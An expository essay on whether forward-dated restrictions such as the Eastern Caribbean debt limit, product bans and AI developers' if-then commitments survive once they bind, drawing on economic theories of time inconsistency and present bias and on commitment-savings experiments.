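# Whether restrictions set for the future survive once they start to bind

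## What a forward-dated restriction is and how to tell whether it survived

The Eastern Caribbean Currency Union is a group of eight small island economies that share the EC dollar. Its Monetary Council, which includes the members' finance ministers, has set a limit on public debt of 60% of annual economic output (GDP). In February 2021, during the pandemic, the Council moved the deadline for meeting the limit from 2030 to 2035 (Eastern Caribbean Central Bank, 2021), the third time it had been postponed. At the end of 2025 the union's debt was about 75% of GDP. According to the International Monetary Fund staff review *Eastern Caribbean Currency Union 2026 Discussion on Common Policies of Member Countries* (2026), only about half of the members will reach 60% by 2035 without further budget measures.

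The debt limit is a *forward-dated restriction*, a limit that somebody adopts now but that binds only after a later date or event. Governments and companies accept many of these, such as a net-zero year, a product ban that takes effect years later, or an AI company's promise to pause if a model becomes too capable. The main questions are how often parties keep such limits once they bind, how often they postpone, weaken or drop them, and why. "Kept" and "broken" are poor categories for answering these questions. For example, no member of the currency union has ever missed the debt deadline, because each deadline was moved before it came.

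### Triggers, escape clauses and sunsets

A restriction *binds* when it forces the restricted party to act differently than it otherwise would. If the 60% limit applied today, it would bind Dominica, whose debt is 105.8% of GDP, and St Vincent and the Grenadines, at 113.1%, but not St Kitts and Nevis, at 58.4%.

The event that starts a rule is its trigger. A *date trigger* is a fixed calendar date. A *capability trigger* starts a rule when an AI system passes a stated level of ability, or a proxy for ability such as training compute (the amount of calculation used to build the system). AI developers have made *if-then commitments* that use capability triggers, promising to add safeguards, or to stop, if a model shows a stated dangerous capability. These commitments mostly concern *frontier models*, those at or near the most capable level yet built, and nobody knows in advance when one will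 bind. In legal scholarship, *Political Paralysis and Timing Rules* (Fagan 2016) describes a similar trigger for a carbon tax, which would begin only if average annual temperature passed a threshold, such as 1.2 degrees above pre-industrial levels, so that people who disagree about the climate could still agree on the rule.

An *escape clause* is a provision, written in advance, that suspends a rule under stated conditions. Grenada invoked one in 2024 after Hurricane Beryl, as Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) note in *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils*, an IMF working paper on budget rules in 123 economies. A government that uses such a clause as written has kept its rule. The difficulty is in ending the suspension. Alonso and colleagues found that some governments extended their pandemic suspensions after the initial shock had subsided.

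A *sunset clause* ends a law on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. It is easy to confuse with a later start date, since both put a future date into a statute, but if lawmakers do nothing, a sunset clause ends the rule while a later start date brings it into force. Gersen (2007) argues in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens when lawmakers do nothing, and that this default matters a great deal because getting anything through a legislature is so hard. In 1994, the US Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years. Some members proposed making the ban permanent, but Congress did not do so, and the ban lapsed. If the statute had instead set the ban to begin after ten years, the same inaction would have let it take effect.

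In *Make Me Democratic, But Not Yet*, the legal scholars Herz-Roiphe and Grewal (2015) call constitutional provisions that take effect only after a long delay "sunrise amendments" and identify six examples in the US Constitution.

In principle, the default favours a restriction with a start date, because its opponents must assemble a majority to change it. In practice the advantage is often smaller. Many rules can't be enforced until a regulator writes standards, and regulators can fail to act just as legislatures can. A target such as the Caribbean debt limit has no automatic effect. If every finance minister does nothing until 2035, the arrival of that date won't bring debt down to the limit.

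### Eight outcomes

Later sections sort what became of each restriction under eight labels.

- *Held*: the rule applied as written. The Eastern Caribbean Central Bank must hold external reserves worth at least 60% of its currency in circulation and other demand liabilities, and the ratio stood at 97.6% in the Eastern Caribbean Central Bank's *Communiqué of the 113th Meeting of the Monetary Council* (2026).
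- *Tightened*: the party made the rule stricter. Of more than 4,000 companies in a count by the consultancy PwC, 37% had raised their climate ambition, according to DevelopmentAid's *Corporate climate scorecard 2025*.
- *Delayed*: the limit stayed the same and the date moved, as with the Caribbean debt limit.
- *Diluted*: the rule survived with weaker content. Panama and Papua New Guinea both loosened their budget targets after the pandemic began, Alonso and colleagues report.
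- *Repealed*: the authority formally withdrew the rule. In February 2021 the Monetary Council rescinded its decision to create a single regional financial regulator, which was a planned institution and not a limit, but the act was of this type.
- *Unenforced*: the rule is in force and breaches have no consequence. Central Africa's monetary community has regional budget rules, and in 2025 it had yet to adopt a mechanism for sanctioning breaches of them.
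- *Disappeared*: the party silently dropped the rule. Finnair had an emissions target for 2020, and when 2020 came its financial statements did not mention it, as Columbia News Service found in *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).
- *Bypassed*: the rule stands, but its trigger misses what its makers meant it to catch. Costa Rica sought to comply with its budget rule by excluding certain entities or spending items from it.

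These categories can overlap. Costa Rica's exclusions could also be classed as dilution, and Finnair announced new targets for 2025 and 2045 when the old one disappeared, which looks a lot like delay. Choosing the wrong baseline is a bigger source of error. In 2021 the Eastern Caribbean Central Bank described 2020 as the "original" debt deadline, but the IMF's *Public Information Notice (PIN) No. 07/13* (2007) records that the date was moved from 2007 to 2020 in July 2006. Anyone who starts from the later document will miss a thirteen-year postponement.

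### Rules that cost nothing to keep

The central bank met the reserve requirement in the list above with 37.6 percentage points to spare. The EC dollar has stood at 2.70 to the US dollar for fifty years, and the bank would presumably want large reserves to defend that rate even if the law didn't require them. The rule's survival is therefore almost no evidence of what the bank would do if complying became difficult.

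Dominica, by contrast, would have to cut its debt by about 46% of GDP to reach 60%, which would take years of budgets tighter than its government would otherwise choose. If St Kitts and Nevis and Dominica were both under the limit in 2035, a simple tally would show two successes, but only Dominica's would be evidence that a government can keep a limit that binds.

Countries with budget rules have 2.8 of them on average, and Alonso and colleagues mention the worry that governments will comply selectively with the ones that do not bind. A high compliance rate may therefore mostly reflect rules that were easy to keep. There is better evidence that a rule binds when the party visibly gives something up to keep it, such as by cancelling a project or withdrawing a product from sale. Behaviour right at the limit is also better evidence than behaviour far inside it.

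### Backsliding and sensible revision

If circumstances change after a government sets a deadline, weakening the restriction can be better than keeping the original date. Counting every change as a failure would misclassify those cases.

Economists use the term *time inconsistency* for cases where a party plans one action but prefers another when the time comes, despite having learned nothing new. Backsliding is a weakening of this sort, in which the party balks at a burden it could have foreseen when it set the restriction. A justified revision rests on new information that would have led the party to choose a different limit if it had known it at the start.

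The 2021 postponement has a fair claim to be a justified revision. Before the pandemic, forecasts had the union's economy growing by 3.2% in 2020. The central bank's estimate afterwards was a contraction of 15%, with tourism down by 75%. The IMF, not known for encouraging governments to borrow, supported the move and warned against "drastic fiscal consolidation", according to Central Banking's *ECCB persuades states to relax fiscal stance*. The 2006 postponement looks weaker. The IMF's notice from that period blames poor spending restraint on social priorities and on building work ahead of the Cricket World Cup, an event that nobody could call a surprise. (The notice does not give this as the reason for moving the date, so it is only suggestive.)

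Several kinds of evidence could help show whether a party loosened a restriction because of new information or because the restriction had become a burden. Documents from the time of adoption may show that the party had already forecast the burden it later complained of. A reason written into an escape clause before anyone needed it is more credible than one given afterwards. The size of the concession should bear some relation to the size of the shock. A party that is really responding to information should also sometimes tighten its limits when the news is good. If every revision goes in the same direction, the burden is the likelier explanation.

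Another sign is what the party does with the extra time, and on this the Caribbean case is less clear. The union's economy grew by 11.9% in 2022, and tourist arrivals have since risen well above their pre-pandemic level. Debt fell from 85.6% of GDP in 2021 to 74.3% in 2023 and then stopped falling. The IMF expects it to stay around 75% through 2030. Its staff attribute the uneven progress partly to repeated external shocks and to large social and investment needs, so the stalled progress does not prove backsliding, but the collapse of 2020 explains less of the shortfall each year.

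Delay can also be valuable in itself. Fagan and Khan, who study when legal rules should start, summarise a 2004 model by Parisi and colleagues. In it, lawmakers delay a rule to the extent that the cost of making it is sunk, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the rule's value is growing and its short-term benefits are small. Gersen makes a related case for temporary laws, which give legislators a fixed occasion to use what they have learned. This suggests asking anyone who proposes a postponement what people will know at the new date that they do not know today.

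### Lead time

A restriction with a distant deadline has more years in which someone can weaken it. Suppose, for illustration, that any rule still intact has a 7% chance of being weakened each year. The share of rules still intact after *t* years is then 0.93^*t*, which is about 86% after 2 years, 48% after 10 and 16% after 25. Rules with long lead times can therefore fail far more often than rules with short ones even if the political pressure in any single year is identical, so a fair comparison has to use yearly rates.

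The assumption of a constant risk may well be wrong. While a deadline is far off, a firm has little reason to spend money fighting it. As the deadline approaches, the firm can put a figure on the cost, and the officials who will have to impose it are in office. Gersen and Posner (2007), in *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions*, point out that the timing of a law determines how its costs and benefits fall on different groups, and near the deadline those who will lose know who they are. So the risk may be small for years and then large. The second column of figures below assumes a 1% chance of weakening in each ordinary year and 30% in each of the last two years before the deadline.

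| Lead time | Intact at the deadline, constant 7% risk | Intact at the deadline, risk clustered in the last two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 86% | 49% |
| 10 years | 48% | 45% |
| 25 years | 16% | 39% |

Shortening the lead time from 25 years to 2 saves most of the rules if the risk is constant, but far fewer if the risk is clustered near the deadline. If it is clustered, a rule halfway to its deadline has hardly been tested. Real cases need not fit either pattern. The Caribbean postponements came roughly one, five and nine years before the deadlines they moved, and the central bank tied the last two to economic shocks. The clustered pattern is even harder to apply to a capability trigger, because nobody can say which years are the last two.

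### Famous failures and complete cohorts

Calculating how often forward-dated restrictions fail requires counting the ones that survived as well as the ones that failed. Limits that take effect on schedule without a fuss rarely make the news, so the cases that people who follow politics remember will tend to make restrictions look more fragile than they are.

The remedy is to follow a complete cohort to the end, meaning every restriction that meets a condition fixed before anyone knows the outcomes. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, did this for the 1,041 companies whose emissions targets ended in 2020. Of these, 88 missed their targets and 320 "disappeared", meaning that the researchers could find no information about the target's outcome in 2020 or after (*Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*,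 their summary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance).

The failure rate depends heavily on how one counts the 320 companies whose targets disappeared. Among the 721 companies that reported an outcome, 88 (12%) failed. If every disappeared target was a miss, the share rises to 39%. The media covered only three of the 88 failures, so anecdotal evidence would have understated the problem here. Spectacular reversals get more publicity than quiet ones, so one cannot assume that famous cases overstate the problem.

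Even with a denominator, a rollback rate can mislead if members drop out of the count. The PwC figures that DevelopmentAid relays, in which 16% of companies scaled back their climate commitments, cover firms that report to CDP, which collects environmental disclosures. A company that abandons its target and also stops reporting may disappear from the figures. Net Zero Climate's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025) covers countries and regions as well as companies, and finds that "rollbacks remain the exception". But many net-zero targets are set for around mid-century, and if the risk of rollback is concentrated near the deadline, we would expect few rollbacks by 2025 whether or not the targets eventually hold.

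## Theories of why later limits are easy to accept and hard to keep

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave the standard explanation of time inconsistency, in which a government abandons its plan despite having learned nothing new. In one of their examples, society would be best off if nobody built houses on a flood plain, but once the houses exist, the government's best option is to protect them with dams and levees. If people believed an announcement that the government would never build levees, they would live elsewhere. But they can predict that it will protect any houses on the plain, so they build there, and the government then builds the levees.

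### Plans that look worse on the day

In the general version there are two periods. The government sets a policy in each, π₁ and π₂, and people make choices x₁ and x₂. What people do in the first period depends partly on what they expect π₂ to be. A government planning ahead should therefore choose π₂ so that

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + (∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0

where S is social welfare and the functions X₁ and X₂ describe how people's choices respond to policy. The last term is the effect of the later policy on earlier behaviour. When the second period arrives, x₁ is history, and a government that picks the best policy from that point on will leave the last term out. The two choices agree only if that term is zero, which means that early behaviour either doesn't respond to expected policy or doesn't matter for welfare.

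Kydland and Prescott, who won the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics partly for this argument, stress that the later government weighs the whole future correctly. But it has no reason to count the effect of its choice on decisions that people have already made, so the limit can fail even though nobody is shortsighted.

Many restrictions set for the future are open to this problem. A government that announces a future ban on petrol cars hopes to steer investment in factories today, and once carmakers have built their factories, the announcement has already had its effect on that investment. Such restrictions can still survive, however. Once an invention exists, consumers would gain if the government cancelled the patent, yet Kydland and Prescott note that few people would seriously consider doing so.

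Their argument needs an audience whose behaviour the government hopes to influence, but *present bias*, a tendency to give extra weight to the present, can produce a similar reversal in one person acting alone. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin describe a choice between seven hours of an unpleasant task on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. They suggest that virtually everyone asked in February would prefer the seven hours, but that on April 1 most people would put the work off.

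The usual formula for present bias comes from a 1968 model by Phelps and Pollak of how one generation weighs the welfare of later ones. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, applied it to a single person over time. Someone facing outcomes u₀ now, u₁ next year, u₂ the year after and so on values them at

u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …)

The factor δ represents ordinary patience and shrinks the value of an outcome a little more for each year of waiting. The factor β shrinks the value of anything that isn't happening now by the same proportion, however far off it is. If β is 1, the person never changes their mind merely because time has passed.

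Suppose a limit brings a loss of 10 on the day it binds and a gain of 15 a year later, with β = 0.6 (the value in Laibson's illustration) and δ = 1. A year before it binds, both the loss and the gain lie in the future, so the plan is worth 0.6 × (15 − 10) = +3 and the decision-maker adopts it. On the day it binds, β no longer shrinks the loss, so the plan is worth −10 + 0.6 × 15 = −1 and the decision-maker postpones it. Doing it next year is again worth +3, so the postponement feels like a firm plan.

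With these numbers, the decision-maker will adopt any limit with a benefit above 10 but will go through with it only if the benefit is above 16.7. Moderately worthwhile limits are therefore at risk.

Foresight helps to some extent. Suppose β is again 0.6 and a company must clean up a polluted site within four years, at a cost of 10 in the first year, 13 in the second, 17 in the third or 22 in the fourth. O'Donoghue and Rabin would call the company naive if it expects to be resolute next year. A naive company compares 10 today with 0.6 × 13 = 7.8 and waits. It reasons the same way in the second and third years, and ends up paying 22. A sophisticated company, which foresees its own weakness, also waits in the first year. But in the second year it realises that it would put off the work in the third, so the alternative to paying 13 now is paying 22 at the end. Since 0.6 × 22 = 13.2, it pays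 the 13.

### Limits that fall on a successor

The people in charge of a government may change between the adoption of a limit and its deadline. Suppose a government gains 3 units of credit with voters by adopting a limit, and whoever is in office when the limit binds loses 10. A government certain to be in office then would refuse the limit, but one with a 20% chance of still being there expects to lose only 2 and accepts. Fagan makes the general point that lawmakers who will not agree to a difficult reform that takes effect now may agree to one that takes effect later.

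A government may also want to constrain a successor with different aims. *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt in a Democracy* (Alesina and Tabellini, 1987) models two parties that alternate in office and prefer different public goods. If the party in power borrows, it can spend more on its preferred good now, and the next government will have to raise taxes and cut spending. The higher taxes hurt the borrowing party whoever wins the election, but the spending cuts hurt it only if it wins, because its rival would have spent the money on something it doesn't value. So a party borrows more when it is less likely to be re-elected and when the two parties' preferences differ more. Similarly, in *Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit* (Persson and Svensson, 1989), a sufficiently stubborn conservative government borrows more because it expects a bigger-spending successor.

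Debt is an unusually strong way to bind a successor. Alesina and Tabellini assume that every government honours its predecessors' debts, and Pettersson calls debt a commitment device because it commits future tax revenue to paying lenders. A statute with a later start date normally has no creditors behind it. The successor can repeal it, and may have opposed it from the start. The successor also has a respectable argument for repeal. Herz-Roiphe and Grewal point out that a generation that makes law only for its successors sidesteps the usual forms of democratic accountability.

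### Losers who do not know it yet

People may also accept a limit because they don't know whether they will lose by it. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) gives an example in which 10% of people already belong to the sector that a reform would favour. Another 20% will be able to move into it, but nobody knows in advance who they are. Each person in both groups will gain 0.3, and each of the other 70% will lose 0.067. For a person outside the favoured sector, the expected gain is (0.3 × 0.2 − 0.067 × 0.7) / 0.9, or about 0.015, so everyone votes for the reform. Afterwards 70% discover that they have lost, and they may repeal the reform if there is a second vote.

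Uncertainty can also lead voters to reject a reform that would benefit most of them. In a second example, 60% of people would gain from the reform, but only 40% know this in advance, because they already belong to the favoured sector. The remaining 60% can't tell which of them will gain, and their expected gain is negative, so this majority votes no. Fernandez and Rodrik point out that accepting a bad reform is easier to correct than rejecting a good one, because voters learn how a reform affects them only after adopting it, and can then reverse it.

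Their main interest is in majority voting, but I would not expect most restrictions to fail that way, because a restriction often has a few large losers and many small winners. Suppose a rule will cost ten of 100 firms 40 each and benefit the other ninety by 5 each. Before anyone knows which firms will lose, each expects to gain 0.5, so all of them support the rule. Once they know, the rule would still win a vote by ninety to ten. But each loser has 40 at stake and good reason to hire lobbyists, while each winner has only 5 at stake and would rather let others do the lobbying.

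Lawmakers can create this sort of uncertainty deliberately by delaying when a rule takes effect. Vermeule (2001), in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, observes that lawmakers know their short-term interests much better than their long-term ones, so short-term interests tend to dominate their decisions. A delayed start removes those interests from the decision. Under the Twenty-Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution, for example, a change in congressional pay takes effect only after the next House election. Members who expect to lose their seats would especially want an immediate raise, but they have little reason to vote for one that a rival may collect. Fagan and Levmore (2017), in *Legislative sunrises*, give the example of an agreement to create new federal judgeships after the next presidential election, made before anyone knows which president will fill them.

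The uncertainty fades as the date approaches. Vermeule expects later decision-makers to try to undo durable rules that hurt them, and often to succeed. They usually know more about current conditions than outside observers, who struggle to tell an honest revision from an opportunistic one. With a capability trigger, the uncertainty could end abruptly for the AI developer whose model reaches the threshold first.

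### Deadlines that slip because nobody prepared

The cost of a limit when it takes effect also depends on how many firms have prepared for it, and a firm prepares only if it thinks the authorities are likely enough to enforce it. Suppose preparing costs a firm 4, and being unprepared when the limit is enforced costs it 10. A firm that thinks enforcement has probability *p* expects to lose 10*p* if it does nothing, so it prepares only if *p* is above 40%.

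Suppose the authority will enforce the rule on schedule only if most firms are ready, because enforcing it against an unready industry would close plants or cause shortages. If each firm expects the others to prepare, it also expects enforcement, so it prepares and the date holds. If each firm expects the others not to prepare, it expects a delay, so it doesn't spend the money and the date slips. Both outcomes are stable because no single firm can do better by acting differently. The same rule, with the same costs and officials, can therefore succeed or fail depending on what firms believe about one another.

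Each firm pays 4 if the date holds and nothing if everyone waits and the date slips, so the industry as a whole has little reason to help the authority. When a trade association tells a regulator that its members aren't ready, that may be true because the members chose not to prepare.

Gersbach and Glazer, in *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems*, study firms that decline to invest in order to force a regulator to void a planned rule. They find that an emissions tax may not solve the problem but that tradeable pollution permits can. With permits, there is an equilibrium in which all firms invest and the government goes ahead, even if nobody trades and the permits are cheap. This is presumably because waiting along with everyone else is risky: if most firms failed to invest, permits would become scarce, and a firm that had cut its emissions could sell its spare ones at a high price.

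Authorities can also try to lower the 40% threshold. A subsidy that reduced the cost of preparing to 2 would lower it to 20%. Doubling the penalty to 20 would in theory have the same effect, but officials may be even less willing to impose that penalty on an unready industry, and firms know this.

A postponement can also make the next deadline less credible. If firms thought enforcement was 60% likely before the first date and 30% likely after it was postponed, they would prepare for the first date but not the second, even if the delay had nothing to do with readiness. This can affect product phase-outs and AI laws with later start dates, where the bodies that write technical standards may also have to be ready.

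### What can hold a limit in place

In the same game, a limit can become easier to keep once firms have invested. A firm that has already spent its 4 gains nothing from a delay, and may resent seeing unprepared rivals excused. Political scientists call it *policy feedback* when a policy changes people's interests and so changes the politics of keeping it. Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) follows several American reforms after their enactment. Congress simplified the tax code in 1986 and then gradually put tax breaks back. Airline deregulation lasted, in part because the airlines reorganised their business around it and the coalition behind the old system broke up.

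Fernandez and Rodrik describe a similar turnaround in trade policy. Authoritarian governments opened the economies of Taiwan and South Korea in the 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s over the opposition of businesses. Businesses later became the strongest defenders of the new policies.

These reforms were already in force when the new interests formed around them. A limit that starts in ten years may have no such defenders for the first nine, so a long lead time is an advantage only if firms invest early. But as Blackmon and Zeckhauser point out in *Fragile Commitments And The Regulatory Process*, a regulated utility that has made an irreversible investment is vulnerable to a regulator who wants to take the value of that investment. Firms that anticipate this may not invest. Kydland and Prescott suspected that oil companies were already holding back investment in the 1970s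 because they expected price controls.

Reputation gives decision-makers a reason to keep a promise they would rather break. In the present-bias example, keeping the promise on the day was worth −1. If breaking it would also lose the decision-maker 2 in trust over later years, keeping it gains 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 in value, for a total of +0.2. This works less well for a government about to leave office, which has less future trust to protect. It also requires other people to notice when someone breaks the promise. Kydland and Prescott preferred simple rules partly because deviations from them are obvious.

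Another approach is to delegate the decision to someone with different priorities. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing central bankers who dislike inflation more than the public does. In the present-bias example, any agent with a β above 0.67 would go ahead on the day. The weak point is the agent's independence, because a government that can dismiss or overrule the agent still faces the temptation it was trying to escape.

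A party can also remove its own options. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) explains how this can be an advantage in bargaining. An army that burns the bridges behind it can't retreat, which makes its threat to fight more believable. Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) is named after Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song without steering towards it. Elster later became more sceptical about applying this idea to constitutions, because the people who write them are often trying to bind others.

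Ulysses also needed a crew that would ignore his orders. Laibson explains that a private contract may be a poor substitute, because the person who signed it will later want to renegotiate it and US courts generally won't enforce a penalty larger than the other side's loss. The economist Robert Strotz, whom Laibson quotes, wrote in 1956 that "Inability to default is the force of the commitment". A company that promises the public it will give up a profitable activity may have no counterparty that can enforce the promise.

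Laibson's model contains a milder device, an asset whose owner must begin selling it one period before receiving the money. The owner can't spend the proceeds on impulse and so has less reason to sell. The same device could protect a law. Suppose a decision to cancel the limit in the present-bias example takes effect only after a year. The decision-maker must then decide a year ahead, when the limit is still worth +3, and so keeps it. Kydland and Prescott suggest something similar for the United States. Congress would legislate monetary and fiscal rules that took effect only after two years, and changing them would be slow and difficult except in emergencies.

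Most forward-dated restrictions lack this protection because the delay applies only to the start of the limit, which comes years after adoption, and the legislature can usually cancel the limit with immediate effect.

### Why an exit can improve a limit

A limit that nobody can escape will also bind when it shouldn't. Suppose the limit in the present-bias example costs 10 in an ordinary year but 30 in a bad one, such as during a war or deep recession, and the benefit is always 15. In a bad year, even a perfectly patient decision-maker would want to suspend it.

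One solution is an escape clause with a penalty for using it, such as an embarrassing public vote. On an ordinary day, going ahead feels like a loss of 1, so a present-biased decision-maker will go ahead if the penalty is more than 1. In a bad year, going ahead feels like a loss of 21 (−30 + 0.6 × 15), so they will use the exit if the penalty is less than 21. A penalty between 1 and 21 therefore gives the right result in both cases. The figures below show the average value of each arrangement from a long-run point of view that weighs losses and gains equally.

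| Arrangement | Bad years are 10% of the total | Bad years are 30% of the total |
|---|---|---|
| No binding limit | 0 | 0 |
| Limit with no exit | +3.0 | −1.0 |
| Limit with an exit that costs 2 | +4.3 | +2.9 |

If bad years are common enough, a rigid limit is worse than none. But an exit is useless if the penalty for using it is too small. With a penalty of 0.5, the decision-maker would use it every year. This may help explain why some governments kept extending their pandemic suspensions of budget rules, since an extension can do much less political damage than the first suspension did.

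Susanne Lohmann developed the idea for central banks in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992). In Lohmann's model, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does, but keeps the power to overrule the banker at a cost. The banker acts independently after small shocks, but after large ones the threat of being overruled leads the banker to move policy close enough to what the government wants that the government never uses its power.

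An escape clause for bad years is harder to design if outsiders can't tell which years are bad. Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos study this problem in *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006), where a decision-maker is tempted to overspend but also has private information about how much spending is justified. They show that the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving, and that under certain conditions on the shocks to spending needs, it requires nothing else. The decision-maker can then choose freely above the minimum. For a government, the equivalent is a cap on borrowing.

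The case for flexibility therefore depends on information that nobody could have written into the rule in advance. A limit is justified only if governments are biased towards current spending. Marina Halac and Pierre Yared note in *A Theory of Fiscal Responsibility and Irresponsibility* that without this bias, the best outcome would be for each government to choose the ideal policy.

### Where the theories disagree

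The theories have different implications for who weakens a limit, when and how. The entries below are inferences from the models, most of which were built for other purposes.

| Theory | When weakening should come | What form it should take |
|---|---|---|
| Kydland and Prescott's time inconsistency | After the people whom officials hoped to influence have made choices they can't reverse | Repeal or non-enforcement by officials whose aims have not changed |
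| Present bias | Just before the cost falls | Short, repeated delays by the people who adopted the limit |
| Turnover | After a change of government, even if the deadline is far off | Repeal |
| Uncertainty about who pays | When the losers learn who they are | Exemptions or weaker terms for organised losers |
| The preparation game | When it becomes clear how many firms are ready | Delay for the whole industry |

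Present bias, newly organised losers and unready firms can all produce a last-minute postponement, so a postponement is weak evidence for any one of these theories. Comparing limits that differ in one respect is more informative. If turnover in government is the main problem, limits should be more likely to survive when the party that adopted them stays in power, whereas re-election should matter much less if the main problem is present bias.

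Another test is to compare limits that cost firms about the same to meet. In the preparation game, an expensive limit can hold if firms are convinced that the others will prepare, and a cheap one can fail if they are not, so firms' expectations some months before the deadline should help predict which limits hold. The uncertainty theory implies that limits whose losers were obvious from the start should be harder to adopt but, once adopted, less likely to meet a new wave of opposition later.

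Demand for commitment devices is another sign of present bias. O'Donoghue and Rabin note that researchers treat devices such as Christmas savings clubs as "smoking guns" for present bias, because people with consistent preferences would have no use for them. In politics the sign is ambiguous, since a government may want a commitment to bind its opponents. Experiments in which the same person makes the commitment and is later bound by it avoid this problem.

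The theories also differ on whether lead time matters. With δ = 1, a present-biased decision-maker finds the limit in the example equally attractive one year ahead and ten years ahead, and balks when it takes effect in either case. Present bias therefore fits the pattern in which failures cluster around that date. Under the turnover theory, each election before the deadline is another chance for an opponent of the limit to take office, which fits the pattern of steady yearly risk, where many more limits survive if the lead time is shorter.

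## Experiments in which people commit now and pay later

In a 2001 survey at a large US company, 24% of employees planned to start saving more in the near future, but only 3% did, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*. Researchers have tried several ways of turning such plans into commitments. In most of their experiments, the person who makes the promise also has to keep it, so it can't fail because the government changes or because the people it hurts organise against it.

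### Support for policies that start later

Delay seems to make a costly policy easier to accept. *Future lock-in* (Rogers and Bazerman, 2008) reports four experiments on choices that people feel they should make but don't want to. One concerned public policies, including one on petrol prices. According to an extract in the Overcoming Bias blog post *Beware Commitment*, the researchers told half the participants that a programme would start in the distant future, for example in two years, and the other half that it would start as soon as possible. Support was higher for the later start.

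Present bias would produce this result, but people may also think about distant events more abstractly. *Harnessing Our Inner Angels and Demons* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2008) gives the example of a salad, which people may think of as healthy in the abstract but as unfilling when they are about to eat it. Similarly, people may think of cleaner air when a petrol tax is two years away, but of the price of filling the tank when it starts tomorrow. If so, support should fade as the start date approaches. The policy experiment can't confirm that, because it recorded what people thought of a proposal, not what they thought when it was about to affect them.

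Phasing in a cost differs from delaying it, and may be less popular. *Constant carbon pricing increases support for climate action compared to ramping up costs over time* (Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout, 2020) reports a survey of people in France, Germany, the UK and the US about climate policies with the same average cost. Respondents preferred a constant cost to one that started low and rose.

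Offering a later start can even backfire. Reiff, Dai and colleagues (2023) argue in *Save More Today or Tomorrow* that workers may infer that saving more isn't urgent if their employer invites them to do it either now or later. The offer works better if the employer first suggests starting now and mentions the later date only to those who decline.

### Promising part of a future pay rise

In the best-known plan of this kind, workers at one company could agree in advance to put part of their future pay rises into retirement savings (Thaler and Benartzi 2004, *Save More Tomorrow*). An adviser offered the plan to workers who had turned down a suggestion to save more immediately. Of these, 78% joined, and 80% of those who joined stayed in the plan through the fourth annual pay rise. Their average saving rate rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of pay in 40 months.

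About 62% of the workers who were offered the plan were still in it after four rises (the product of the two percentages), although they could have left at any time by filling in a form. The study had no randomly chosen control group, so some of those who joined might have saved more anyway.

Many US employers raise workers' retirement contributions automatically unless the worker opts out. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, found that at five such firms, only 40% of the workers still employed on the date of the first increase accepted it. In a larger sample of 21 plans, acceptance was 43% on the first date, 36% on the second and 29% on the third. These rates are generous, because they count workers who had opted out and later returned as accepting.

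Benartzi, Peleg and Thaler had earlier estimated acceptance at about 85%. But for all except one of their plans, the data ended before the first increase took effect, so they could count only the workers who had opted out in advance. (In the exception, 9% opted out.) Anyone who counts surviving net-zero targets decades before the deadline has the same problem.

Acceptance was higher elsewhere: 47% on the first date among previously passive savers in Oregon's state programme, and 63% after one year and 60% after three in plans run by the investment company Vanguard. But the long-run effect on savings may be small. Choi and colleagues compared 62,430 workers hired in the year after nine firms introduced automatic enrolment, automatic increases or both with 55,937 hired in the year before. At the two firms that added only automatic increases, saving rose by 0.2% of income. Most of the increases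 would have happened anyway, because workers who weren't subject to them raised their own contributions over time. Workers also changed jobs often, which could put them back at the bottom of the contribution scale, and they cashed out 42% of their balances when they left.

### Contracts with a penalty for giving up

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested a stricter device with a rural bank in the Philippines. The bank offered a random sample of 710 clients an account that they could not draw on until they reached a date or a sum they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, but 202 clients (28%) opened one. After a year, savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among clients offered the account than in the control group, or about $8 more per client. Account holders did not have to keep depositing, and John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, notes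 that half never made a second deposit and that only six of the 62 who had chosen a target sum reached it within the year.

With a locked account, a client who gives up still owns the money. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tried a harsher contract on Filipino smokers. A bank offered 781 of them an account in which to deposit their cigarette money for six months. Anyone who then failed a urine test for nicotine lost the whole balance to charity. Only 83 smokers (11%) signed, and 66% of them failed. But smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely than the control group to pass a surprise test at 12 months, when they no longer had any money at stake. (Karlan was also president of stickK.com, a website that offers such contracts.)

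Most people who signed the contract broke it, but it still helped smokers quit. The share of commitments that people keep can be a poor measure of how much they achieve.

John's trial with another Philippine bank shows when people give up on a commitment. Clients agreed to make fixed weekly or fortnightly deposits towards an expense such as school fees, typically over about four and a half months. They chose their own penalty for falling three deposits behind, which had to be at least 150 or 250 pesos. For most clients, the penalty was about a day's wage.

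Of the 423 people who received the offer, 159 signed. The opening deposit was due to the bank a week later, and 45 of the signers never paid it. Of the 114 who opened an account, 51 completed their plans, which is 45% of account holders and 32% of signers. The other 63 (55%) defaulted, including 35 who paid nothing after the opening deposit.

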